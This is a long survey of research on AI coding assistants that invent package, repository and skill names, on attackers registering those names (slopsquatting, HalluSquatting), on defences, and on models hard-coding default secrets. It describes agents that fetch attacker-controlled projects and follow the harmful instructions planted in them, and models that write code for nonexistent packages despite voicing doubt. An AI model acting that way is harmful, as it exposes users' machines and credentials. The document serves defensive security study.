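Spracklen and colleagues released their prompts in January 2025, so the prompts may have entered the training text of the five models, which would bias the rates downward. Churilov wanted to match the 2024 set exactly, so he wrote no new prompts to measure this effect. He also read only the first name in each "pip install" command and ignored other installation tools, so he missed some invented names.

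He also tested the models without tools. A coding agent can search the web or query a registry before it suggests a package, which cuts the number of invented names by about half, according to TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*. Schipper went through 135 of his own agent sessions from August 2026 and found 121 install commands with 34 distinct package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and that was his own unpublished package. This is consistent with a low rate of invented names but does not establish one. If 4% of names were invented, a sample of 34 would contain none about a quarter of the time.

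Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since April 2026, but no comparable count of them seems to have appeared. The closest is an informal trial of Gemini 3.5 Flash at its low setting, described in *Day 7｜AI 幻想出來的套件名，有可能變成真的* by the Taiwanese blogger cyt0809 (2026). On 7 August the blogger asked the model for npm packages for five common jobs, such as checking login tokens and limiting request rates, and all five suggested packages existed. Of eight packages suggested for less common jobs, two did not exist, one for reloading configuration files in a running system and one for verifying client certificates in a particular web framework.

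## Invented names that someone registered

Churilov did not establish why people had registered some of the names his models invented. Three other names have better-documented histories. Security researchers registered huggingface-cli and react-codeshift and tracked the downloads. Someone else registered unused-imports and used it to collect data from the machines that installed it.

### huggingface-cli

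Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli. In early 2024, users got it by installing the package huggingface_hub. Lanyado found in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) that models instead generated the command "pip install huggingface-cli". PyPI had no package of that name, so he uploaded an empty one in December 2023.

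The mistake resembles confusing module names with package names. The tool exists and the model gives its correct name, but PyPI lists it under a different one. People can make the same mistake without using a model.

Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. A registry counts a download whenever a machine fetches the package's files, even if no person requested them. Mirrors, which copy the whole registry, and security scanners routinely fetch new releases. Automated builds can reinstall a project's packages every time someone changes the code, so one busy project can account for hundreds of downloads.

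Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from scanners. The text of his post gives no download count for it. The second package also can't correct for automated builds, because no project would list a nonsense name as a dependency. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item about the experiment, put the first package's downloads at just over 15,000 for about the same period and cautioned that generated code may not have caused them.

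Some of the downloads probably came from documentation. *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (The Register, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, contained the wrong command. Anyone who followed those instructions added a download without asking a model. The Register counts Alibaba among the businesses fooled by AI, but neither it nor Lanyado shows where Alibaba's developers got the command. They may have copied it from a model or guessed it from the name of the tool. Testing the command would not have warned them, because by then Lanyado's package existed and installed without an error.

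The same post is the source of the two hallucination rates that Spracklen and colleagues could not account for, 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5. It dates from March 2024, not 2023. Lanyado had asked four models 47,803 "how to" questions covering five programming languages. According to The Register, the rates are shares of answers that contained an invented package. Spracklen and colleagues measured the share of package names that were invented, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

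He also included Go and .NET, and all four models invented many names for both. Outsiders could not have claimed many of these names. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented addresses pointed to accounts or domains that already had an owner. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft's.

### react-codeshift

The JavaScript command npx runs a program from an npm package and offers to download the package if it is not on the machine. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, searched public code for npx commands that named packages nobody had published. One name, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 repositories. Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 and uploaded an empty package.

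Two real tools have similar names. Facebook's jscodeshift rewrites JavaScript code in bulk, and react-codemod applies such rewrites to code that uses React, a library for building web pages. Eriksen concludes that a model blended the two names.

He traced the name to a single commit (a recorded change to a repository) on 17 October 2025. It added 47 skill files, which are text instructions that a coding agent loads for particular kinds of task. He describes the files as model-generated and apparently unreviewed. At least two of them contained npx commands for react-codeshift, with file paths that imitate those of real tools. He does not identify the model or show its output. Still, the evidence that a model made up the name is stronger here than for huggingface-cli, because no tool called react-codeshift existed for a person to look for.

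All 237 repositories that contained the name when he registered it trace back to that commit. About 100 are forks (copies of a whole repository) that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 was a major project. The count therefore measures how often people copied one mistake, not how often models invent the name.

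The package had about 74 downloads on its release day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says that a package nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none afterwards. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files.

It is reasonable to guess that agents made the downloads, since the name appeared mainly in files written for them. But there were only 12 downloads, and npm's counts do not record who or what made them. A person who copied the command, an automated build or a late scanner would be counted the same way. He gives no daily figures for other unwanted packages, so it is hard to judge how reliably their downloads drop to zero.

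In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports on 128 unpublished names that he and his colleagues found in npx commands and registered, 14 of them in July 2025 and the rest by January 2026. Together, the packages drew 121,539 downloads in seven months. He treats the downloads of any package with fewer than about 100 in total as probably all noise. The six-day total for react-codeshift, about 86, is below that threshold, so the case for real use depends entirely on the timing of the downloads.

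Three of the 128 names made up 79% of the downloads, and each belongs to a real tool whose package has a different name. The most popular of them, with almost 4,000 downloads in one week, was openapi-generator-cli, which is the name of a real package without its npm scope. Mistakes like this are common in ordinary documentation and build scripts, so an unregistered name can get many installs even when no model is involved.

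### The word slopsquatting and the unused-imports package

In 2023 Lanyado described the danger of attackers registering invented names, but the word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, who builds tools for tracking open-source packages, was talking to Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, about registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist. These logs would show which invented names people most often try to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon, and it caught on.

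Six months later the word appeared in reports of a real campaign on npm, which Koi Security named PhantomRaven. Koi announced in October 2025 that it had found 126 malicious packages, including unused-imports, with more than 86,000 installs in total. The packages contained only a harmless script, but installing one made npm fetch a second package from the author's server, and that package collected data. Scanners that checked only the code on npm missed the malicious code.

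The public reports narrow down when someone registered unused-imports but do not give the exact day. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports that the package fetched its payload from a domain created on 7 August 2025. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, lists version 9.9.0 as malicious in an entry dated 27 October 2025 (*Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)*, 2025), so that version must have appeared between the two dates. By early 2026 npm had replaced the package with a placeholder.

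ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, has a plugin called eslint-plugin-unused-imports, which gets about 4.2 million downloads a week. According to npm's *eslint-plugin-unused-imports* page, users install the plugin under its full name but write "unused-imports" in ESLint's settings. A developer who remembers the settings can easily type the short name into an install command without a model suggesting it.

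Koi Security says that an AI assistant "might suggest" the short name, but reports no test in which one did. It also says that victims installed PhantomRaven packages on AI advice. Its evidence is that some other packages list these packages as dependencies, which does not show where the developers got the names.

Other names in the campaign seem less likely to have come from models. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) reported 83 more packages, bringing the total to more than 200, and noted that the packages imitate organisations such as Adobe and Airbnb. Misal and Raj, of the security company Endor Labs, found another 88 packages from November 2025 to February 2026. They call the strategy slopsquatting, but they explain many of the names as a bet that developers would leave out the scope when typing a package name, which is a human mistake and closer to typosquatting.

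Whether the campaign was an attack is also disputed. OSV describes the payload as a stealer of npm, git and build-system tokens. In March 2026, after Endor Labs had published its findings, the packages' author told the company that there had been no malicious intent. The author said the aim was to show organisations that their build systems were vulnerable, and to gather evidence for bug bounty reports, which companies pay for. Misal and Raj concluded that no secrets or credentials appear to have been taken, but the code did collect email addresses, computer names, network addresses and details of build systems.

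They softened their wording but still gave reasons for doubt. The packages collected far more data than a test required and carried no notice that they were research, and their author had used more than 50 disposable accounts. The author removed the data-collecting code from one server in March, but new packages attributed to the same person kept appearing until at least 26 April.

*What is Slopsquatting?*, by Durnas, reports that the package unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. She lists AI advice, leftover dependencies and outdated documentation as possible reasons. She also concedes that Aikido, where she and Eriksen both work, cannot prove what people intended when they registered such names.

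No public report seems to trace a confirmed theft or infection to a name that a model invented. One of the packages registered after Churilov's test contained malware, but he does not report any victims. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware described another npm campaign as AI slopsquatting. It included a malicious package that posed as a payment toolkit and ran a hidden file as soon as a program imported it. However, a plausible package name does not by itself show that a model suggested it, or that anyone installed the package for that reason. Proving this would take a record of the model's answer and a record of the installation, and victims rarely publish either.

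### Invented repositories and skills

Coding agents also fetch code by name from places other than package registries. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project's address combines the owner's account name with the project's name. Users who ask an agent to clone (copy) a project often give only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner's. If it supplies the name of an account that doesn't exist, an outsider can register that account and publish something there under the project's name.

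Spira, Cohen and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, call this attack HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, released in July 2026. They report more than 14,000 runs on 16 GitHub repositories, and further tests on 14 skills. The highest rate of invented addresses was 85% for cloning repositories and 100% for installing skills according to the abstract, but up to 100% for both according to the introduction. Average rates depend heavily on the age of the project and the software around the model.

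The team first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without tools, for a command to clone each project, 100 times per project. The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers for five repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% of answers for ten created in 2025. In 53 of the 60 model-project pairs for the 2025 repositories, the model never gave the right owner. The models were right only about projects older than their training cutoffs. Newer models would presumably give the right addresses for these ten projects and fail on later ones.

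An attacker could not have used most of the wrong addresses. Only 27% of the answers about the recent projects contained an address that an outsider could have claimed. Many of the other answers contained the name of a real GitHub account unrelated to the project. Five of the six models sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "username" in place of the owner's name.

The team then tested the models inside coding agents, which can search the web. It recorded the agents' commands without executing them. The table shows the results for the ten recent projects. The last column leaves out runs that produced no usable address.

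| Software | Model | Runs with a web search | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | Six models | None | 92.4% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI | Four Google and OpenAI models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Cursor CLI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

Sonnet was right in every run where it searched and in no others. The wording of the request also mattered. In Cursor CLI, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the user told it to clone a project and in 2% when the user asked it to print the command for doing so. Its rate of wrong addresses was 12% with the first request and 98% with the second.

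The skill tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and ClawHub, its public marketplace of more than 56,000 skills. Each skill on ClawHub has a title and a separate identifier for installing it, and the two often differ. When a user asked for a skill by its title, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to install an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials (91%). The rate for individual skills ranged from 20% to 100%. The team had picked skills whose names it expected to cause errors, so 91% is not the rate for skills in general.

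*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), another study from July, looked at skills that models recommend. Some invented skill names recurred in as many as 7.8 out of 10 repetitions on average, and models from different companies invented the same ones. The 500 most common names made up 57% of the invented recommendations in its repeat test, a concentration like the one in Churilov's count. About 15% of the distinct names matched packages on PyPI or npm, which suggests that models reuse package naming patterns for skills. In a harmless trial, the researchers published a placeholder skill under one of the invented names. When they told a coding agent to install its own recommendation, it searched GitHub, found the placeholder and installed it.

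Spira and colleagues also tested whether an agent that fetched the wrong project or skill would then follow harmful instructions in it. They registered one GitHub account and filled it with a copy of the genuine project, so that any stranger who found it got working software. They added the harmful material only to copies on their own machines. Six coding assistants fetched the wrong project or skill and followed the harmful instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, with 20 trials for each combination of assistant and model. Three personal assistants did so in 40% to 100% of trials, with ten trials for each combination.

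The team published only harmless copies, so the tests did not show whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware checks would stop a real attacker. The paper acknowledges this and cites a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so the checks do not stop everything. The botnet in the title, a network of hijacked computers, is a projection. The researchers did not build one and do not report that anyone else has. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the attack as an incident in which "the harm is realized".

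The team had notified companies from at least early February 2026. GitHub replied that people may create repositories under any available name, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic closed the report because it concerned model output in other companies' products, and referred the team to a separate address for model behaviour, which had not answered. OpenAI ruled the content of model responses out of scope. Cursor's bounty programme excludes requests to run untrusted instructions, and Cursor counted cloning an untrusted repository as one. OpenClaw said that its security model treats any skill the user chooses to install as trusted. That does not address the attack, in which the user chose a different skill. NanoClaw, a smaller assistant that also uses ClawHub, answered that any damage would stay inside the isolated environment where its agents run.

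Other replies left room for changes. Google filed a bug without promising a fix, the developers of the coding assistant Cline said they would consider warnings or guardrails, and xAI's safety team took the report for evaluation. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but pointed out that an attack would still work only if its scans let a malicious skill through. It was considering reserving high-risk names and making assistants check a skill's details before installing it. When the paper came out, the researchers still planned to inform the maker of Windsurf, another coding assistant they had tested.

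## Tests of defences against invented package names

A program can look up each package name in the registry and reject any that are missing. This adds little protection by itself, since the installer already returns an error for unregistered names. Its main use is to let a model or agent correct the name before a person sees it or copies it into a file.

Checking that a package name exists in the registry stops working once an attacker registers the name. A lookup on PyPI would have rejected huggingface-cli until Lanyado uploaded his test package in December 2023, and accepted it afterwards. Spracklen and colleagues dismissed this kind of check in 2024 for that reason, without testing it.

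### Checking the package as well as the name

Raj and Sahu added a second check for names that are already on PyPI. Their program looks up the package names in a model's code. If a name exists, a small trained classifier uses ten features to judge whether the package looks suspicious. Eight describe the name, such as its length and its distance from a list of 15,000 popular packages. The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package's record links to GitHub. If the program flags a name, the model rewrites the code at a higher temperature. If that also fails, a larger model takes over.

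Raj and Sahu tested the program on 300 handwritten prompts, 105 of which were meant to lure the model into using a fake package. Llama 3.1 8B passed the check on its first try for 186 prompts, and the retry fixed another 28. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, fixed 14 of the 85 failures it received. In total, 228 prompts (76%) ended with code that passed the program's check. The larger model probably helped so little because both models belong to Meta's Llama family and often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup model from a different family but did not test one.

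The 76% figure depends on the detector's own classifications. The detector flagged correct import names such as PIL, which makes the figure too low. Fake packages with ordinary-looking metadata would make it too high, but Raj and Sahu did not test for them.

A one-line rule that treats a package as suspicious if it has no listed maintainers and no GitHub link worked as well as the classifier. On a scale where 1 means no missed fakes and no false alarms, the rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98. But a package that does not exist has neither maintainers nor a link, so the score is weak evidence of how well the rule recognises registered fakes. PyPI's public interface also hides maintainers from everyone except a project's administrators. In live use the rule may therefore depend only on the GitHub link, which an attacker can easily add.

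*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* describes a similar check based on a package's age, number of releases, author and summary. On code that six models wrote for 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, it flagged ten snippets that a plain lookup had accepted, all because of the same two PyPI packages. Neither package was in OSV's malware records, and the researchers did not determine whether either was malicious. The detector gave each flag a probability of only about 30%. The paper reports a significant advantage over the plain lookup (p = 0.002), but the test treats the ten snippets as independent even though they involve only two packages.

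### Retrieval, self-checking and retraining

Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods, separately and together, for stopping DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B from inventing package names.

The retrieval test used the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages. Llama 2 wrote questions that each package could help answer, which produced 65,000 short statements linking a package to a subject. When a user asked for code, the software added the five statements closest to the request to the prompt, so the model had the names of real packages before it answered.

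In the self-checking test, the model was asked whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it said no, it answered again with an instruction to avoid the invalid name, up to five times.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They removed every answer with an invented name from the output of their main experiment and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 560,000 answers.

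| Method | DeepSeek, invented names | CodeLlama, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, because the model classified most packages as valid, including those it had invented. Retrieval halved CodeLlama's rate of invented package names but reduced DeepSeek's much less.

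Of the individual methods, fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most, but it also did the most harm to the models' coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek's share of solved problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The combined method includes the fine-tuned model, so it presumably does the same harm, and it improved on fine-tuning alone by less than one percentage point. Spracklen and colleagues suggest using retrieval and self-checking until someone finds a less harmful way to retrain. They do not mention a separate set of test prompts, so some of the improvement may come from prompts that the retrained models had already seen.

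### Unlearning invented names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to get the benefit of retraining without the loss of coding ability. Their method, adaptive unlearning, aims to change a model only where it names packages. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a set of prompts and lists the packages it would use.
2. A program checks each name against a copy of PyPI's package list.
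3. Training raises the probability of the names on the list, lowers the probability of the others, and keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would write.
4. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues with the new version.

The team trained two DeepSeek models on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced both real and invented names, and then tested them on 40 rewordings written by ChatGPT. The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.8% to 6.1% for the 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Training with six rewordings per prompt reduced the rate of invented names to 3.9%, compared with 12.7% when the team trained on the original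 prompts alone.

The paper describes the test prompts as unseen, but they cover the same 20 tasks as the training prompts. The model may have learned which packages suit those tasks. A test on new tasks would show whether it had also stopped inventing names in general.

The method also depends on the PyPI list, which the paper calls the oracle. An attacker could poison it by registering an invented name before the team copies the list. Training would then treat the attacker's package as valid and make the model more likely to suggest it. A live lookup would start rejecting the name as soon as PyPI removed the package, but the retrained model would keep suggesting it until someone trained it again. The 2024 fine-tuning has the same weakness, since it used a registry list to decide which answers to keep.

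### Allowing only valid names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and restricts which package names it can write. The software monitors the model's output as it is generated. When the model starts an install command inside a code block, the software checks the unfinished package name against a list of all valid names before each new token. It sets the score of any token that can't lead to a name on the list to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

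Suppose the list contained only pandas, pandas-stubs and polars. After "pip install pandas", the model could only stop or continue towards pandas-stubs. If it began an invented name with "pandas-", it would have to finish with pandas-stubs, whether or not the user needed that package.

The real list had 706,618 PyPI names. Building a searchable version took 4.4 seconds, so the software builds it once, stores it and loads it in less than a tenth of a second for each request. Liu and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a second model to write prompts likely to draw out invented names. Without a defence, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages in the answers did not exist. With PackMonitor the rate was zero for all five models, and the answers took 7% to 28% longer. The rate was also zero for DeepSeek and CodeLlama on the 2024 prompts.

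The result is zero by design, because the software blocks every name that is not on its list of registered packages. It applies only to "pip install" commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues did not cover coding agents or the files in which projects list their packages. A fake package that someone has already registered would be on the list, so the model could still suggest it.

HumanEval scores were identical with and without PackMonitor. This is expected, because PackMonitor restricts only install commands and HumanEval problems involve writing short functions. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the valid package names that replaced invented ones suited the task.

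### Eight small models, four languages

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that work while a model is answering, including retrieval, self-checking and greedy decoding. They asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

The other four change how the model chooses tokens. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that have a much higher probability under a strong model than under a weak one. DoLa compares the late and early layers of a single model in the same way, and active layer-contrastive decoding makes this comparison for only some tokens. Nudging takes tokens from a second model when the first model's predictions are uncertain.

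Without a defence, 29.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. Retrieval reduced this to 18.1%, the lowest average, and gave the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. But it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript, where the average rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm package index they searched, or the search settings, caused this rise. Self-checking and greedy decoding each reduced the overall rate to 25.6%. DoLa raised it to 38.0%, mostly because it performed very badly on the two DeepSeek models.

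A defence can also lower the rate of invented names by making a model recommend fewer or less useful packages. Djire and colleagues therefore scored the recommendations against packages whose descriptions resembled the task. Greedy decoding scored highest on all five versions of this measure and needs no extra software, so it is a sensible default for someone who can't set up retrieval.

All of the defences did much worse when the prompt told the model to install a nonexistent package. Without a defence, the rate of invented names in these tests ranged from 46.6% to 92.5%. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but in 21 combinations the lowest rate was still above 40%. Methods that only change how the model picks tokens don't use information about which packages exist, so the model tends to keep the name the user supplied.

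### Requests for packages that do not exist

A user or agent may get a nonexistent name from another source, such as the skill files that spread react-codeshift. The model should ideally say that the package does not exist and perhaps offer a real one. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how often models do this. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar ones that had a solution. Some of the impossible ones asked for an algorithm that a theorem rules out, and others named a package or software feature that had never existed. They gave the requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the answers. Its verdicts matched human ones for 94% of a sample of 138.

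The models wrote code as though the impossible request made sense in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the rest they gave another sound answer, such as correcting a misspelled package name. Nothing suggests that the low refusal rate results from avoiding needless refusals elsewhere, since the models wrongly refused only 1 of the 1,547 solvable requests.

The table shows how often models of different sizes went along with an impossible request.

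| Model size | Ruled out by theory | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising fake packages. A model can learn a well-known theorem from many documents, but it has none from which to learn that a particular made-up package does not exist. Compression may explain part of the difference between sizes, because the team applied it only to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

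One request asked about a nonexistent npm package, supposedly for loading a program's settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, gave an install command, a list of options and a tip about keeping secrets out of shared code. For 33 of the 270 requests, at least 16 models treated a nonexistent package as real.

The models refused mainly when a request looked wrong. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package name in only 14% of cases, but a correctly spelled, fictional npm package in 94%. The wording around the name also mattered. The models complied with 64% of the impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, and with 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this difference may come from the requests themselves.

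Lack of knowledge does not explain every failure. In 19% of the cases where models went along with a request, they warned that it might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a tool could hold back code when the model expresses such doubt, but they did not build one. They also recommend checking names against the registry, though this would miss a wrong name that is registered to another package. One model, for example, recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files under a name that belongs to an unrelated machine-learning package from 2015.

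Raj and Sahu reached a more hopeful conclusion from ten prompts that each named a fake package. Llama 3.1 8B used the requested name once, produced a similar name that their detector flagged three times, and switched to real packages six times. They took this as a sign that recent training gives models a basic defence. Ten prompts are too few to outweigh the results of Dasu and of Djire and their colleagues, who tested hundreds or thousands of requests. None of the three studies tested how the leading commercial models respond to such requests.

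### Measures outside the model

An organisation can restrict its developers and agents to an approved list of packages, which would block a registered fake unless someone approved it. Spracklen and colleagues expected such a list to work better than a plain registry lookup but called it a blunt tool that needs constant updating, and they did not test one. PackMonitor could enforce an approved list instead of the full PyPI list. Liu and colleagues found that a list of about 7,000 names loaded in two milliseconds, but they did not measure how often a short list would block a package a developer needed.

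Lockfiles record the exact versions of a project's packages so that later installations fetch the same ones. They can stop a later build from fetching anything new, but they don't help when a developer or agent first adds a fake package, because the lockfile then records the fake. The paper on Bayesian-calibrated detection recommends tools that scan lockfiles for known malware as a complement to its own check, but doesn't test the combination. Such a scan would not have flagged the two packages that the paper's metadata check found.

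Requiring a person to approve each installation is another common recommendation that these studies did not test. The reviewer could look up the package's owner and release date, but approval based only on the model's answer would be much weaker. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the model with the lowest failure rate described a nonexistent npm package as a Microsoft product, which might reassure a reviewer. Raj and Sahu surveyed 24 students about the web version of their detector, and 21 said they would use it. The survey measured satisfaction, not whether the tool helped them spot fake packages.

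Registries can also refuse to let anyone register a name that models often invent. This is the only one of the four measures with any published numbers. The registries already kept outsiders from claiming more than half of the names on Churilov's original list, but nobody has reported how many harmful installations such blocks prevent. A registry would have to keep adding names as new models invent different ones, and it might block some names that honest developers would want.

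## Repeated secrets and default logins in 20,656 generated web applications

A default password can go into use without causing an error, unlike an invented package name. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) measured how often models put default passwords and other stock values into applications they wrote entirely from a prompt. Invicti sells a scanner that tests websites for security flaws.

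### Building and checking the applications

The company's researcher generated 20,656 web applications, including an expense tracker and a restaurant ordering site. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max, and smaller models such as GPT-5 mini. The researcher varied the temperature, as well as the theme, programming language, framework and required features in the prompts. Every prompt asked for a production-ready application. This matters because a model asked for a demonstration could reasonably fill in a sample password.

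The researcher first ran several static analysis tools, which look for flaws in source code without running it. Most of their alerts were wrong. The researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious ones by hand, and only a handful were real. The useful findings came from reading a few dozen applications in full, where the same secrets, logins and page addresses appeared repeatedly.

Some well-known flaws, including SQL injection, were rarer than the researcher had expected. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, which lets the visitor alter it. The restaurant site avoided this by passing the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, and it accepted only a fixed set of order statuses. Three years earlier, a colleague had studied GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and concluded that its suggestions often ignored security. The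 comparison between the two studies is informal because the new one gives no rate for SQL injection.

### The values that recurred

The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications (5.7%), and several models used it. Each model also reused certain secrets of its own in unrelated applications. GPT-5's most common secret was a phrase similar to "supersecretkey". The models put these values in configuration and settings files as database passwords, service keys and secrets for signing login tokens.

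Logins were repeated too. Many applications contained the address user@example.com with the password "password123", and others paired an administrator's address with an equally common password. Nobody can receive mail at example.com because the domain is reserved, but an application can accept a login without sending mail. Invicti considers stock logins possibly worse than stock secrets because they can lead directly to account takeover.

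It also reports that the same addresses for login and registration pages, such as /api/login, recur across applications, but notes that this is not always a weakness. It is hardly a weakness, since visitors have to be able to find the login page.

As with invented package names, repetition helps an attacker. Guessing "supersecretkey" alone would match a string in about one application in 17.

Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* describes a smaller test, in which a researcher at the software consultancy generated several applications and noticed similar wording in their "secret" values. Many were instructions to replace the value, sometimes followed by a few digits. The researcher points out that such phrases may be missing from existing lists of common passwords but that an attacker could collect them from models. The post gives four examples and no count, so it adds little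 to the 5.7% figure except that the wording can repeat even when the exact string does not.

### What a signing secret does

A web server needs some way to recognise a visitor who has already logged in. Many applications use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of text that the server issues at login and the browser sends back with every request. The token contains data about the user, such as an account number and a role, followed by a signature that the server computes from the data and a secret:

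signature = f(data, secret)

The function f is public, and anyone who holds the token can read its data. Only the secret is private. If a user changes the data, the old signature no longer matches, and the user can't compute a new one without the secret. When a request arrives, the server recomputes the signature and accepts the token if the two match. The server usually keeps no list of the tokens it has issued, so the match is its only evidence that a token is genuine.

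Anyone who knows the secret can sign a token containing any data, including an administrator role, and the server cannot distinguish it from a token it issued. Invicti demonstrated this on the restaurant site, which GPT-5 had written with the secret it used most often. Starting from a customer's account, the researcher gained control of the orders and the menu.

An attacker who knows the secret can forge a token without the administrator's password, so a stronger password doesn't prevent forgery. The site's owner has to replace the secret, which also invalidates every token in use and forces all users to log in again.

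Infinum's first two test applications, both written by Gemini Pro, show that adding signatures solves only part of the problem. The prompt for the first did not mention security, and the application stored each user's role in the browser without a signature, so any user could have changed their role. For the second, the researcher asked for security throughout and the model added signed tokens, but the review still lists predictable secrets among the application's remaining faults.

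### Academic counts of hard-coded credentials

Academic researchers have mostly counted credentials in short pieces of code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, found 82 hard-coded credentials in the 567 samples. Many were keys that Flask, a Python web framework, uses to sign session cookies. These keys do the same job as the signing secret in a login token. The tasks came from a set written to invite security mistakes, and seven of them targeted hard-coded credentials, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

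Gemini produced 24 of the credentials, IBM's watsonx 21 and GPT-4o 10, while Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced none. The other six tools averaged about 14 each on the same tasks, so the zero is unlikely to be chance. This suggests that a company can train or filter such credentials out of a product's output. CodeWhisperer was also the only tool that never switched on Flask's debugging mode, which can expose a live site to attackers. Morkonda and colleagues think its designers deliberately kept the mode off.

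Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, had five models, including GPT-5, complete ten unfinished programs in each of four languages. They collected 2,000 samples before trying any fixes. Hard-coded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses in Python, 17.7% in JavaScript, 18.5% in Go and 27.8% in Java. These percentages depend on how many other weaknesses each language had. Go had the fewest flawed samples, so its 18.5% represents fewer credentials than the same share would in JavaScript.

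Each model often wrote placeholders such as "your_username", and in JavaScript the credentials were usually in the lines that connect to a database. Such a value is a harmless placeholder if the database already exists, but a default credential if the program also creates the database. A tool that reads only a few lines of code can't distinguish the two cases and reports both as hard-coded credentials.

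The third count comes from Sonar, which sells the static analysis tool it used. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) tested five models on 4,442 Java tasks and found that hard-coded credentials made up 10% to 30% of each model's vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities were only about 2% of all the problems the tool reported. The percentages work out to about 100 hard-coded credentials in 22,210 programs, or fewer than one in 200. Many programming exercises need no password, whereas almost every web application with user accounts needs at least one secret.

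Sabra and colleagues suggest that a model treats a password in code like any other text, because nothing in the code marks it as sensitive. This explanation fits the way models write, but the study did not test it. CodeWhisperer's result of zero shows that the behavior is avoidable.

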